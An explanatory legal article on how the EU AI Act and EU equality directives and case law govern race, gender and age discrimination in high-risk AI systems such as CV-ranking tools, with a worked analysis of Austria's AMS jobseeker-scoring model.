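# Preventing racial, gender and age discrimination in high-risk AI systems: what EU law requires

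## Which AI systems are covered, who must act and from when

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It applies directly in every member state and grades AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses and imposes heavy duties on a larger group of "high-risk" uses and few or none on the rest. The European Commission proposed the law in 2021, and it will take full effect in 2028, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

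Bias is one of the risks that led to the high-risk rules. A program that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers usually learns from past records. If those records reflect prejudice against women, older workers or an ethnic minority, the program can repeat it in thousands of decisions, and the people it turns down seldom learn why. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives this opacity as a reason for legislating. If nobody can find out how a system reached its result, it is hard to tell whether it unfairly disadvantaged an applicant for a job or a public benefit.

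The Act follows the method of EU product-safety law, which governs products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Before the first sale, the maker must show that the product meets certain legal requirements. Public inspectors, called market surveillance authorities, may later check it and order corrections. The AI Act extends this method from physical safety to fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. Ordinary anti-discrimination law mostly applies after someone has been disadvantaged and complained, whereas the AI Act requires the maker to act before the system is sold. The two apply alongside each other. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), even a use listed among the official examples must still comply with all other legislation.

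The European Parliament and Council amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk duties would have begun. It postponed those duties, revised one of the ways a system can qualify as high-risk, and changed the rules on sensitive data. Commentary from before July 2026 often gives the wrong dates.

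### Provider and deployer

Most duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional capacity. An employer that builds an AI system for its own use is both a provider and a deployer.

In an invented example, a software firm builds a CV-ranking tool and sells it to a retail chain. The firm trained the tool on 20,000 past applications to retail employers, each marked "hired" or "not hired". The tool uses an applicant's work history, education, dates and postcode to produce a score from 0 to 100. The retailer has 1,000 applications for trainee-manager posts. Its recruiters read the 200 CVs with the highest scores and may add others by hand, though they rarely do. The software firm is the provider and the retailer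 is the deployer. The first sale takes place in March 2028.

Under Article 25(1), a deployer can become the provider by putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifying such a system, or changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. If the invented retailer relabelled the ranking tool as its own product, it would take on the provider's duties unless the contract allocated them otherwise.

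The change of purpose is the easiest of these to overlook. Suppose the retailer had a general-purpose chatbot score applicants instead of buying a ranking tool. If the chatbot's supplier had properly ruled out such uses, the retailer would become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have to do all of a provider's work on bias for a model whose training data it has never seen, and it could hardly comply without the supplier's help. The amended Article 25(2) obliges the original provider to help by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. But that obligation does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, as the supplier did here. The retailer might still invoke Article 25(4), which requires a provider and its suppliers to agree in writing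 on the information and technical access needed for compliance.

On the European Commission's reading, if a supplier presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system counts as intended for those uses too. Prohibiting a use in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing or worked examples promote that use. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

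### Deciding whether a system is high-risk

The Act covers only AI systems, which it defines as machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A fixed rule that a recruiter writes by hand, such as "discard anyone without a driving licence", generally falls outside that definition. Such a rule can still discriminate, and ordinary discrimination law applies to it.

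The Act bans some AI systems, so its high-risk rules do not apply to them. The European Commission lists nine prohibited practices, including emotion recognition in workplaces and schools and the use of biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics. An interview tool that infers applicants' emotions from their faces is therefore unlawful, even if its maker has carefully tested it for bias. The Act makes an exception for emotion recognition used for medical or safety purposes.

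AI systems in between can be high-risk by two routes, through the regulated products in Annex I or the list of uses in Annex III. The European Commission published draft guidelines on both routes on 19 May 2026. They had been due by 2 February, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026). Secure Privacy, a software vendor, reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have adopted one. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But they are the most detailed official interpretation available, and inspectors will probably start from them.

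**Regulated products (Annex I).** An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. Medical devices are the main example, and the Commission mentions AI in robot-assisted surgery. This category matters for discrimination when a device works less well for some patients than for others, for example when imaging software misses more disease on darker skin.

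The Omnibus tied the route more closely to physical danger. A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Features that serve only convenience, efficiency or performance do not count unless their malfunction would be dangerous. A voice control that works poorly with some accents therefore does not count unless a misheard command could hurt someone.

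Two further changes reduce how far the Act applies directly to products. The Omnibus moved machinery to a part of Annex I where only a few of the Act's articles apply, and the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. For the remaining products, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where it will limit the Act's requirements because sector law already protects people equally well. It may limit the article on bias in data, among others.

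**Listed uses (Annex III).** Most of the systems that raise questions of race, gender and age discrimination come in through this list.

| Area | Uses on the list |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Remote identification; categorisation by sensitive attributes; emotion recognition where lawful |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity |
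| Education | Admission; marking; assessing the level of education a person should receive; detecting cheating |
| Employment | Recruitment and selection; promotion and dismissal; allocating tasks by personal traits; monitoring performance |
| Essential services | Eligibility for public benefits; creditworthiness; risk and pricing in life and health insurance; emergency calls |
| Law enforcement | Risk of becoming a victim; polygraphs; reliability of evidence; risk of offending; profiling in investigations |
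| Migration and borders | Polygraphs; risk assessment of travellers; asylum, visa and residence applications; identification |
| Justice and democracy | Assisting judges and arbitrators; influencing elections |

The list is exhaustive, although the Commission can amend it under certain conditions. It includes pricing software for life insurance but not for car insurance, regardless of how either affects older customers. In explaining the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council cite tools that score applications for public permits and licences as a source of bias outside the high-risk category. Distinctions within each entry can also be fine. The credit entry covers only natural persons, so it excludes a system that scores a company from its balance sheet. On the European Commission's reading, it also excludes a system that assesses the owner who backs a company loan, because the company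 is the main beneficiary.

A system's intended purpose, as the provider describes it in instructions, sales material and technical documents, determines whether it is on the list. Human review does not change this, so a provider cannot take a ranking tool off the list by requiring a recruiter to approve each result. The Act requires such oversight of high-risk systems anyway.

The Commission reads the recruitment entry broadly, to include the targeting of job advertisements. A system that selects which social-media users see a vacancy, for instance by age or professional background, is covered because it affects who hears of the job. Such a system is always high-risk if it profiles people. The entry does not cover choosing a website for its general readership, because anyone who visits can see the advertisement. It also excludes tools for applicants, such as one that helps a candidate rewrite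 a CV, and tools that flag discriminatory wording in job advertisements.

### The exemptions, and how profiling removes them

Article 6(3) lets a provider treat a system on the Annex III list as not high-risk if it meets any one of four conditions. All four are meant to cover systems that do not materially influence the decision. The Commission wants the conditions read narrowly, as its hiring examples show.

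- *A narrow procedural task.* Software that checks a lawyer's bar membership against the official register and returns "confirmed" or "not confirmed" qualifies, and so does software that schedules interviews. Software that scores or ranks applications, or labels them "useful" and "less useful", does not.
- *Improving the result of completed human work.* The system may flag errors or contradictions in a finished assessment. It may not produce a substantially different answer.
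- *Detecting patterns in past decisions.* An employer may use AI to search its anonymised hiring records for signs of bias, provided that the system takes no part in live recruitment and that a person properly reviews what it finds.
- *A preparatory task.* Indexing, searching and supplying general reference material qualify. A recommendation on a particular case does not.

The lines between these exemptions are not always clear. The draft classes a tool that organises incoming CVs into a searchable database as a narrow procedural task, but cites the lettered point for preparatory tasks. The error makes little difference, because a system needs to meet only one of the conditions and may meet both.

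None of the four applies if the system profiles people. The Act uses the definition in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, under which profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as performance at work, economic situation, health, reliability or behaviour. Predicting who will do a job well is clearly profiling, but sorting people by age or sex is not necessarily, because it need not involve any judgement about them. The bias-detection tool in the third example would lose the exemption if it also evaluated the individual recruiters whose decisions it examines, because it would then be profiling them. In practice, Article 6(3) therefore mostly helps clerical software, and very few systems that assess individual people can use it.

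A provider cannot avoid the high-risk rules by splitting a system into parts that seem harmless. The European Commission treats several modules as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, and it treats AI agents that coordinate with one another the same way. For example, a CV parser that would be exempt on its own loses the exemption once it feeds a ranking model.

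The exemption's weak point is that providers decide for themselves whether they qualify, without prior approval. The provider must document what the system is for, why it falls on the list, which condition it meets and why it does no profiling, and must enter the system in a public EU database. The Omnibus shortened the database entry but kept the requirement. A market surveillance authority can demand the documentation, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. These safeguards only work if someone checks the provider's claim. The Commission encourages companies that buy AI systems to check the database, and they have good reason to, because an exemption removes the deployer's high-risk duties as well as the provider's.

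The invented CV-ranking tool is clearly high-risk. It is an AI system because it learns from data, and none of the bans apply to it. It evaluates job applicants, so it falls under the employment entry of Annex III. The Commission's draft guidelines describe almost the same product: software that compares CVs with job descriptions or past hiring data and produces scores or a "top 5", which recruiters can override. The Commission classes that software as high-risk because the scores are a primary input to the decision, and notes that it could rank candidates of a certain gender lower. No exemption applies, because scoring people is neither a procedural nor a preparatory task, and profiling every applicant would rule out an exemption anyway. If the firm removed the scores and sold only a searchable CV archive, the product would no longer be high-risk.

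### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than the original Act provided. For Annex I systems they apply from 2 August 2028, a delay of a year. The European Parliament and Council justify the postponement on the grounds that technical standards, guidance and the national supervisory authorities were late, and that keeping the old date would have raised the cost of compliance without good reason. Their claim that the amendments leave the level of protection intact is hard to reconcile with the delay, during which employers and lenders may keep using systems whose makers have no duty under the Act to examine them for bias. In the meantime, discrimination law still applies, as do most of the Act's bans, which took effect in February 2025, and Article 4a, which permits the use of sensitive data to look for bias under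 strict conditions.

Systems that reach the market before the relevant date get a further exemption, which has no general end date. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to the providers and deployers of these systems only if the design changes significantly afterwards. The draft guidelines, which predate the amendment, still give 2 August 2026 as the cut-off. The exemption depends on when the first unit of a given type and model reached the market. Once a provider has lawfully sold one copy, it may keep selling identical copies without any of the high-risk duties. If the invented firm had sold its ranking tool to another customer in November 2027, it could have supplied the same version to the retailer in March 2028, and neither company would have had to carry out the Act's work on bias.

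This gives providers a reason to launch early and then leave the design alone. That is a problem for bias, because correcting a skewed model may end the exemption. It is also unclear how large a change must be to end it, and whether retraining an old model on newer CVs would count. Recital 177 of the original Act equates a "significant change" with a "substantial modification", but the definition of that term refers partly to what the provider planned for in its first conformity assessment, and an exempt system has never had one.

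Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. A benefits office that buys a scoring system in 2027 therefore has a deadline, while a private employer with a system of the same age may never have one.

Once the rules do apply, the duties that bear on bias fall as follows.

| Article | Duty | Who bears it |
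|---|---|---|
| 9 | Identify and reduce risks to fundamental rights throughout the system's life | Provider |
| 10 | Examine training, validation and test data for bias; prevent and correct it | Provider |
| 11 | Draw up technical documentation | Provider |
| 13 | Supply instructions, including, where appropriate, performance for particular groups | Provider |
| 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee it | Provider |
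| 15 | Ensure accuracy; limit feedback loops in systems that keep learning | Provider |
| 17 | Run a quality management system | Provider |
| 26 | Follow the instructions, assign competent oversight, monitor the system, and use relevant and representative input data where the deployer controls it | Deployer |
| 27 | Assess the impact on fundamental rights before first use | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of credit-scoring and life or health insurance systems |
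| 43 | Complete the conformity assessment before sale | Provider |
| 72 and 73 | Monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents | Provider |

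## What EU law counts as discrimination by race, gender or age

Article 10(2)(f) of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that are likely to endanger people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights, or result in "discrimination prohibited under Union law". The Act does not define that last phrase, which takes its meaning from older equality legislation and the case law of the Court of Justice. The Act also does not set a measure of bias. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* that it leaves the choice to providers, standard-setters and ultimately the interpretation of non-discrimination law.

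### The equality directives and their gaps

A directive is an EU law that member states must carry out through national legislation. The equality directives protect six characteristics: age, disability, gender, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation (van Bekkum, 2025, *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*). The scope of protection varies by characteristic. Five directives matter for race, sex and age.

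| Sector | Racial or ethnic origin | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment and vocational training | 2000/43 | 2006/54 | 2000/78 |
| State social security | 2000/43 | 79/7, for listed risks such as sickness, old age and unemployment | None |
| School education | 2000/43 | None | None |
| Goods and services, including housing, credit and insurance | 2000/43 | 2004/113 | None |

All three bans apply to a recruitment tool such as the invented CV-ranking system, but only the ban on racial discrimination applies to a tool that marks school exams. Universities differ from schools because the Court of Justice treats most university courses as vocational training.

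Age has the narrowest protection. In 2008 the Commission proposed a directive that would have extended it to goods and services, but the proposal needs the unanimous consent of the member states, which they failed to reach in more than fifteen years of negotiation. Article 6 of Directive 2023/2225 on consumer credit has closed part of the gap for lending. It prohibits discriminatory conditions for granting credit on any ground in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which includes age. Member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026. It allows different conditions if objective criteria justify them, and it does not cover mortgages or most loans above €100,000. The EU's specific bans therefore do not cover a mortgage score or a life insurance price that worsens with age.

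The directives also cover policing and migration poorly, though both are on the AI Act's high-risk list. Directive 2000/43 excludes the rules on entry and residence of non-EU nationals, and it is doubtful how far it applies to police work. Directive 2016/680, on data protection in law enforcement, bans profiling that results in discrimination on the basis of special categories of data, which include ethnic origin but not sex or age.

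Directive 2000/43 does not cover differences of treatment based on nationality, meaning citizenship. A system that deducts points for a foreign passport does not necessarily discriminate by ethnic origin, although it may do so indirectly.

The directives set a minimum, and national law can go further. Germany's General Equal Treatment Act, for example, covers age discrimination in private insurance and standardised consumer transactions. A provider that checked only for discrimination "prohibited under Union law" could satisfy that part of Article 10 and still sell a German customer a system whose use was unlawful.

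### Whether the Charter fills the gaps

Article 21 of the Charter prohibits discrimination on any ground, including sex, race, ethnic origin and age, and does not limit the ban to particular sectors. Article 10 of the AI Act mentions fundamental rights separately from prohibited discrimination. One argument is that providers must therefore also look for biases that the directives do not cover, such as lower mortgage scores for older applicants.

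The separate mention proves little by itself, since fundamental rights also include privacy and a fair trial. Recital 58 of the Act is better evidence, because it warns that credit-scoring systems may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination and lists age alongside ethnic origin and gender. This suggests that the legislators did not mean providers of such systems to ignore age.

The main objection is that Article 51 of the Charter addresses the EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law, but not private lenders. It also prevents the Charter from extending the scope of EU law. In *Bartsch* (2008), the Court of Justice refused to apply the ban on age discrimination to a company pension dispute that had no link to EU law at the relevant time. In *Egenberger* (2018), it held that individuals can rely on Article 21 against a private employer, but that case concerned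 religion at work, which Directive 2000/78 already covered.

These cases concern who can sue whom, while Article 10 concerns what a provider must examine before sale. The AI Act can require a firm to look for a harmful pattern without making every instance of it unlawful. On the more persuasive reading, the provider of a mortgage-scoring system must therefore examine it for age bias and take appropriate measures against any it finds. A 68-year-old whom the lender rejects does not gain a discrimination claim from this duty and would have to rely on national law.

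### Direct discrimination

Direct discrimination occurs when someone treats a person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected ground. The comparison can be hypothetical, so a woman does not have to find an actual man with the same CV. Intention is not required, so an employer that deducts points from applicants for being female discriminates directly even if it has no hostility to women and the deduction makes its predictions more accurate.

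Directive 2004/113 required insurers to charge men and women the same premiums, but it let member states permit differences where accurate actuarial data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. A Belgian consumer association challenged this exception in *Test-Achats* (2011). The Court of Justice held that an exception without a time limit defeated the directive's aim of equal premiums and was incompatible with the Charter. It struck the exception down with effect from 21 December 2012, so charging men and women different premiums became unlawful even where accurate data supported the difference. Insurers could still set premiums by age, because no directive required equal treatment by age in insurance.

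A model can still discriminate directly after the protected field is removed, because the Court treats some criteria as inseparable from a protected ground. In *Dekker* (1990) it held that refusing to hire a woman because she was pregnant was direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused for that reason. In *Andersen* (2010) it applied similar reasoning to a rule that depended on eligibility for an old-age pension, and found direct age discrimination. A graduation year in a CV is less closely tied to age, because some people graduate late, but a model that used it to estimate age would come close to direct discrimination.

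The law allows few exceptions to the ban on direct discrimination by race or sex. An employer can rely on a characteristic that is a genuine and determining requirement of the job, such as sex when casting certain acting roles. Separate rules cover positive action, meaning measures that compensate for existing disadvantages.

Age differs from race and gender in that Article 6(1) of Directive 2000/78 lets member states allow direct distinctions by age if a legitimate aim objectively justifies them and the means are appropriate and necessary. Legitimate aims can include those related to employment policy, the labour market and vocational training. The distinctions listed as examples include a maximum recruitment age based on the training a post requires or the need for a reasonable period of work before retirement.

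An employer cannot simply declare a preference for younger staff legitimate. In *Age Concern England* (2009), the Court held that the aims must be social policy objectives in the public interest, not an employer's own wish to cut costs or become more competitive, although national law may leave employers some flexibility in pursuing them. The means must also go no further than necessary. *Mangold* (2005) concerned a German law that let employers offer unlimited successive fixed-term contracts to anyone aged 52 or over. Helping older unemployed people back into work was a legitimate aim, but the law went further than necessary because it applied to everyone of that age, whether or not they had been unemployed.

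Evidence about the particular job can decide a case. In *Wolf* (2010), the Court accepted a maximum recruitment age of 30 for German firefighters after the German government submitted data on how physical capacity declines with age. In *Vital Pérez* (2014), it rejected the same limit for local police in the Spanish city of Oviedo, whose duties were less physically demanding and whose recruits took fitness tests anyway. The invented retailer would struggle to defend an age penalty for trainee managers on either basis.

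### Indirect discrimination and the justification test

Most bias in AI systems arises from data fields that look neutral, so the rules on indirect discrimination are usually the relevant ones, as Grazioso and colleagues argue. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice would put people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless it is objectively justified. The word "would" means that nobody has to have suffered the disadvantage yet, so a provider can assess the risk before it sells the system.

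Suppose the invented CV-ranking tool deducts points for any employment gap longer than six months. This moves more women than men down the ranking, because more women have taken time out to care for children. A court would consider these questions in turn.

1. *Is there a neutral criterion?* The deduction applies to everyone with a gap. In a complex model with hundreds of interacting fields, it may be impossible to isolate one such rule, and a claimant would probably challenge the ranking as a whole.
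2. *Does it put women at a particular disadvantage?* This requires a comparison with men in the same pool of applicants.
3. *Does it pursue a legitimate aim?* Selecting people likely to complete the training programme would probably qualify. Reproducing past hiring decisions would not, unless those decisions themselves served such an aim.
4. *Is it appropriate?* The deduction must actually help to achieve the aim. If people with gaps complete the programme as often as others, the defence fails here.
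5. *Is it necessary?* If the tool could ignore gaps for parental leave and predict completion about as well, the retailer had a less harmful option.
6. *Is the harm proportionate?* Even a necessary criterion fails if the disadvantage is excessive compared with the aim.

*CHEZ* (2015) concerned an electricity company in the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa. The company placed its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a district where most residents were Roma, but at 1.7 metres elsewhere. It said it did this to prevent tampering and illegal connections. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a shop in the district but was not Roma, complained of discrimination. The Court held that she could do so because she suffered the disadvantage alongside her Roma neighbours.

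The Court left the final decision to the Bulgarian court. It said the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had adopted it for reasons connected with the residents' ethnic origin, and that stereotypes about Roma customers could be evidence of this. Otherwise it could be indirect discrimination. Preventing fraud was a legitimate aim, but the Bulgarian court had to consider whether other measures would work and whether the practice was disproportionate, given that it stigmatised a whole district and kept residents from reading their own meters. A model that scores applicants by postcode raises the same questions, and an applicant from outside the ethnic group may be able to challenge it.

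Two years later, the Court limited this protection in *Jyske Finans*. A Danish lender had asked a borrower for extra identification because his driving licence showed that he was born in Bosnia and Herzegovina. The Court found neither direct nor indirect discrimination based on ethnic origin. Ethnicity depends on a combination of factors such as language, religion, culture and background, and country of birth could not by itself establish it. The lender's rule also did not single out a particular ethnic group, because it covered everyone born outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association. A disadvantage to "people born abroad" is therefore harder to classify as ethnic discrimination than a disadvantage to Roma, and a provider would have to examine how its system affects specific ethnic groups among those born abroad.

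### How large a disparity must be

EU law sets no percentage above which a disparity becomes discrimination. The leading case, *Seymour-Smith* (1999), concerned a British rule that protected employees against unfair dismissal only after two years' service. According to the European Court of Justice's *The Court of Justice clarifies the concept of indirect discrimination* (1999), Nicole Seymour-Smith and Laura Perez lost their jobs after about fifteen months, and a tribunal refused to consider their claims. They argued that fewer women than men could meet the requirement. When the rule took effect in 1985, 77.4% of male workers and 68.9% of female workers had two years' service, according to the earlier English judgment in *Regina v Secretary of State for Employment, Ex Parte Seymour-Smith and Another* (1995).

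The Court asked whether a "considerably smaller percentage" of women than men could comply, according to the text of the ruling on Lexploria, a legal database. It thought the 1985 figures did not, on their face, show such a difference, but added that a smaller disparity could suffice if it stayed fairly constant over a long period. National courts also had to check that the figures covered enough people and did not reflect chance or a short-term effect.

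British judges had already disagreed about the same numbers. The Divisional Court found the difference too small, while the Court of Appeal sided with the women, according to the House of Lords judgment on BAILII, a public archive of case law. When the case returned to the House of Lords in 2000, three of the five judges found a slight but consistent disadvantage to women. The women still lost because the Lords accepted the government's justification that the rule encouraged recruitment, according to Personnel Today's *Sex-bias ruling not cut and dry, warn lawyers* (2000). The Court of Justice had warned that "mere generalisations" about recruitment would not be enough to justify the rule.

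In the United States, federal guidelines from 1978 set a rule of thumb under which enforcement agencies generally treated a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it was below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate. Smaller differences can count if they are statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not if they are based on small numbers of people. The guidelines do not cover age. In 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on disparate impact, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination, but software firms still use the four-fifths threshold in bias audits.

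The four-fifths rule compares groups' success rates, whereas counsel for Seymour-Smith and Perez wanted to compare failure rates. The choice makes a large difference. The table shows the 1985 figures alongside a hypothetical result in which the CV-ranking tool shortlists 16% of women and 24% of men.

| | Women who succeed | Men who succeed | Gap | Women's success rate ÷ men's | Women's failure rate ÷ men's |
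|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years' service, 1985 | 68.9% | 77.4% | 8.5 points | 0.89 | 1.38 |
| Invented shortlist | 16% | 24% | 8 points | 0.67 | 1.11 |

The shortlist and the British rule produce almost equal gaps in percentage points. The shortlist looks much worse when success rates are compared, since its ratio is below the American threshold of 0.8 and the British rule's is well above it, but the ranking reverses when failure rates are compared. A provider can therefore make the same system look better or worse by reporting only one of these ratios.

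Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that fixed thresholds also raise false alarms in small groups, where rates vary by chance, and miss real disparities in large ones. The Court's approach can take both problems into account, but it gives providers very little guidance in advance.

Later case law may have lowered the bar. In *CHEZ* the Court said that a "particular disadvantage" need not be serious, obvious or especially significant, as long as people of a given ethnic origin are the ones particularly affected. But in the same judgment it repeated an older formula about measures that disadvantage far more people with the characteristic than without it. The directives' recitals also allow national law to accept proof by any means, including statistics, so a claimant may not always need figures. A provider therefore cannot safely treat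 a ratio of 0.8 as a pass mark in Europe. A lower ratio does not establish discrimination, because the measure may still be justified, but the disparity may shift the burden of proof to the defendant.

### Combined grounds

A system can treat women and men equally on average, and older and younger people equally on average, yet still disadvantage older women. Suppose the invented retailer's 1,000 applicants divide evenly into four groups, and the shortlist of 200 looks like this.

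| | Under 50 | 50 and over | Both ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 75 of 250 (30%) | 25 of 250 (10%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| Men | 25 of 250 (10%) | 75 of 250 (30%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| Both sexes | 100 of 500 (20%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |

An AI system may disadvantage people of a particular sex and age even when separate checks by sex and by age find nothing. The Court of Justice made such cases difficult to win in *Parris* (2016). David Parris, a retired lecturer at Trinity College Dublin, wanted his male partner to receive a survivor's pension. The scheme paid one only if the member had married or entered a civil partnership before turning 60. Irish law did not recognise civil partnerships until 2011, when Parris was already over 60, so he could never have met the condition. The Court held that combining sexual orientation and age could not create a new category of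 discrimination when it had found none on either ground alone.

An older woman rejected by the hypothetical tool might still be able to claim ordinary sex discrimination by comparing herself only with men of her own age, who reach the shortlist three times as often. *Parris* does not clearly rule this out, but a court would have to accept the narrower comparison. Since *Parris*, Directive 2023/970 on pay transparency has expressly recognised discrimination based on sex combined with another protected ground, but only for pay. Whether or not such a claim would succeed, a provider has reason to check for bias against groups such as older women, because the AI Act's duty to examine bias is not limited to single grounds.

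### The Austrian employment service's scoring model

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, is one of the few organisations that publish the weights their systems give to protected characteristics. From 2016 it developed a model called AMAS to estimate each jobseeker's chance of finding work. *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) documents the method and includes one of its equations.

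The equation is a logistic regression that predicts whether someone will have at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months. It adds up points for the person's characteristics and converts the total, *s*, into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). The reference person is an Austrian man under 30 who has no more than compulsory schooling, a service job, steady past employment, and no care duties or health impairment, and who lives in a district with a favourable labour market. His total is 0.10, which gives a chance of 52%. The following table changes one characteristic at a time, except in the care-duties row, which compares him with a woman who has such duties.

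| Characteristic | Coefficient | Predicted chance |
|---|---|---|
| Reference person | – | 52% |
| Woman | −0.14 | 49% |
| Aged 30 to 49 | −0.13 | 49% |
| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 | 35% |
| Citizen of another EU country | +0.16 | 56% |
| Citizen of a non-EU country | −0.05 | 51% |
| Woman with care duties | −0.14 and −0.15 | 45% |

The model sorted people into three groups: high, for those with a short-term chance of employment above 66%; low, for those with less than a 25% chance of working 180 days within two years; and middle, for everyone else. Most support was to go to the middle group. Sources differ on what the low group would have received. Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025) write in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* that the AMS would have passed these people to outside providers without giving them its own support measures. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm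 complies with GDPR Article 22*, which draws on a later judgment, reports that they kept access to 90–95% of measures but not to expensive specialist training.

A lower score is therefore not always a disadvantage. For example, a young Austrian man and woman may both match the reference person except for one earlier, short period of unemployment and, in her case, her sex. With the extra 0.65 points for that period, the man has a 68% chance and the woman 65%. This places him in the high group and her in the middle one, so he may lose support because of his sex. Near the lower boundary, a woman could lose specialist training because of the same kind of deduction, but the published equation is not enough to calculate how often, because the low group depends on the two-year prediction.

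The gender term looks like direct discrimination wherever it moves someone into a less favourable group. Directive 2006/54 covers vocational guidance and training, which the AMS provides. An accurate statistical link between sex and employment is not a defence to direct sex discrimination, and *Test-Achats* suggests that the Court would be unlikely to accept such an argument. A document published by the Austrian digital rights group epicenter.works defends the model because the AMS already used these characteristics to define target groups for its programmes. That might help if a programme were lawful positive action for women, but it does not justify using sex in a general score.

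**Care duties.** The documentation applies this term only to women. The model's results table reflects this, with 81,000 combinations of characteristics instead of the 108,000 it would have if care duties counted for both sexes. Since a father with the same responsibilities gets no deduction, this too is a direct distinction by sex. If the term applied to both sexes but affected women more often, it would be a question of indirect discrimination.

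The age terms are also direct distinctions, and in the equation being 50 or over roughly halves the odds of finding work. But they are the easiest to defend, because Article 6(1) of Directive 2000/78 allows labour-market policy to justify differences in treatment by age. The 2020 article *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* describes the system's purpose as making counselling more efficient and labour-market programmes more effective, which is plausibly a legitimate aim. The AMS would still have had to show that it needed age bands as broad as "50 and over" when it already had each person's employment history, health limitations and occupation.

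The deduction for non-EU citizens is not direct racial discrimination, because Directive 2000/43 excludes nationality. A claimant could argue that it indirectly disadvantages particular ethnic groups, but would have to overcome *Jyske Finans*. The bonus for other EU citizens may be the greater legal problem. A young man with an apprenticeship and experience in production, who otherwise matches the reference person, scores 63% as an Austrian and 67% as a Hungarian. The Hungarian enters the high group and receives less support, although Article 5 of Regulation 492/2011 entitles jobseekers from other member states to the same help from employment offices as nationals.

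Most of the remaining terms, such as region, occupation and career history, are neutral and could amount only to indirect discrimination. For instance, having spent few days in past employment lowers the score by 0.74 points, and people who have interrupted their careers to care for children are more likely to lose those points.

Achterhold and colleagues tested the model on data about young jobseekers in Vienna. It misclassified more than 30% of them and, despite its negative coefficient for women, tended to place women wrongly in the high group, where they would have had lower priority for support. The sample provides little evidence about older workers, and the AMS used the published regression only to represent a more complicated sorting procedure. But an error rate that high would make it harder to argue that the protected characteristics were an appropriate means of allocating support.

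No court decided these questions, because the litigation was about data protection. In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority banned the system from 1 January 2021, the day its use was to become compulsory for advisers, unless the AMS found a suitable legal basis. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban that December. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), annulled that judgment. It accepted that Austrian law gave the AMS a sufficient basis for processing the data. But following a new Court of Justice ruling on credit scores, it held that the AMAS score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if it largely determined which group a person entered, even though an adviser formally made the final decision. It sent the case back because the lower court had not established how advisers used the score.

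On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the AMS again. According to PPC Land, the court found that advisers interviewed every jobseeker, were trained to question the score, and could correct it without the system reversing the change. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the authority could still attempt an extraordinary appeal. The AMS had already deleted everything connected with the system in autumn 2020, at a loss of about €2.5 million, and its head, Johannes Kopf, said in VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* that it would not revive the project.

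## Checking the training data for bias

Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets out how providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias. It covers the data used to train the model (training data), the data used to tune it (validation data), and the data held back for an independent evaluation at the end (test data). If a system involves no training, for example because it draws inferences from encoded expert knowledge, the rules apply only to its test data under Article 10(6). The Omnibus replaced paragraph 5, on sensitive data, with Article 4a.

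Suppose the firm behind the invented CV-ranking tool is preparing a new version. It has doubled its archive to 40,000 past applications and now labels each one "invited" or "not invited", depending on whether recruiters offered the applicant an interview. People over 55 account for 1,600 of the records, or 4%, but the firm expects them to make up 16% of the applicants the tool will score. Recruiters invited 10% of the applicants over 55 and 25% of all applicants. Article 10(2) lists eight matters for the firm to work through.

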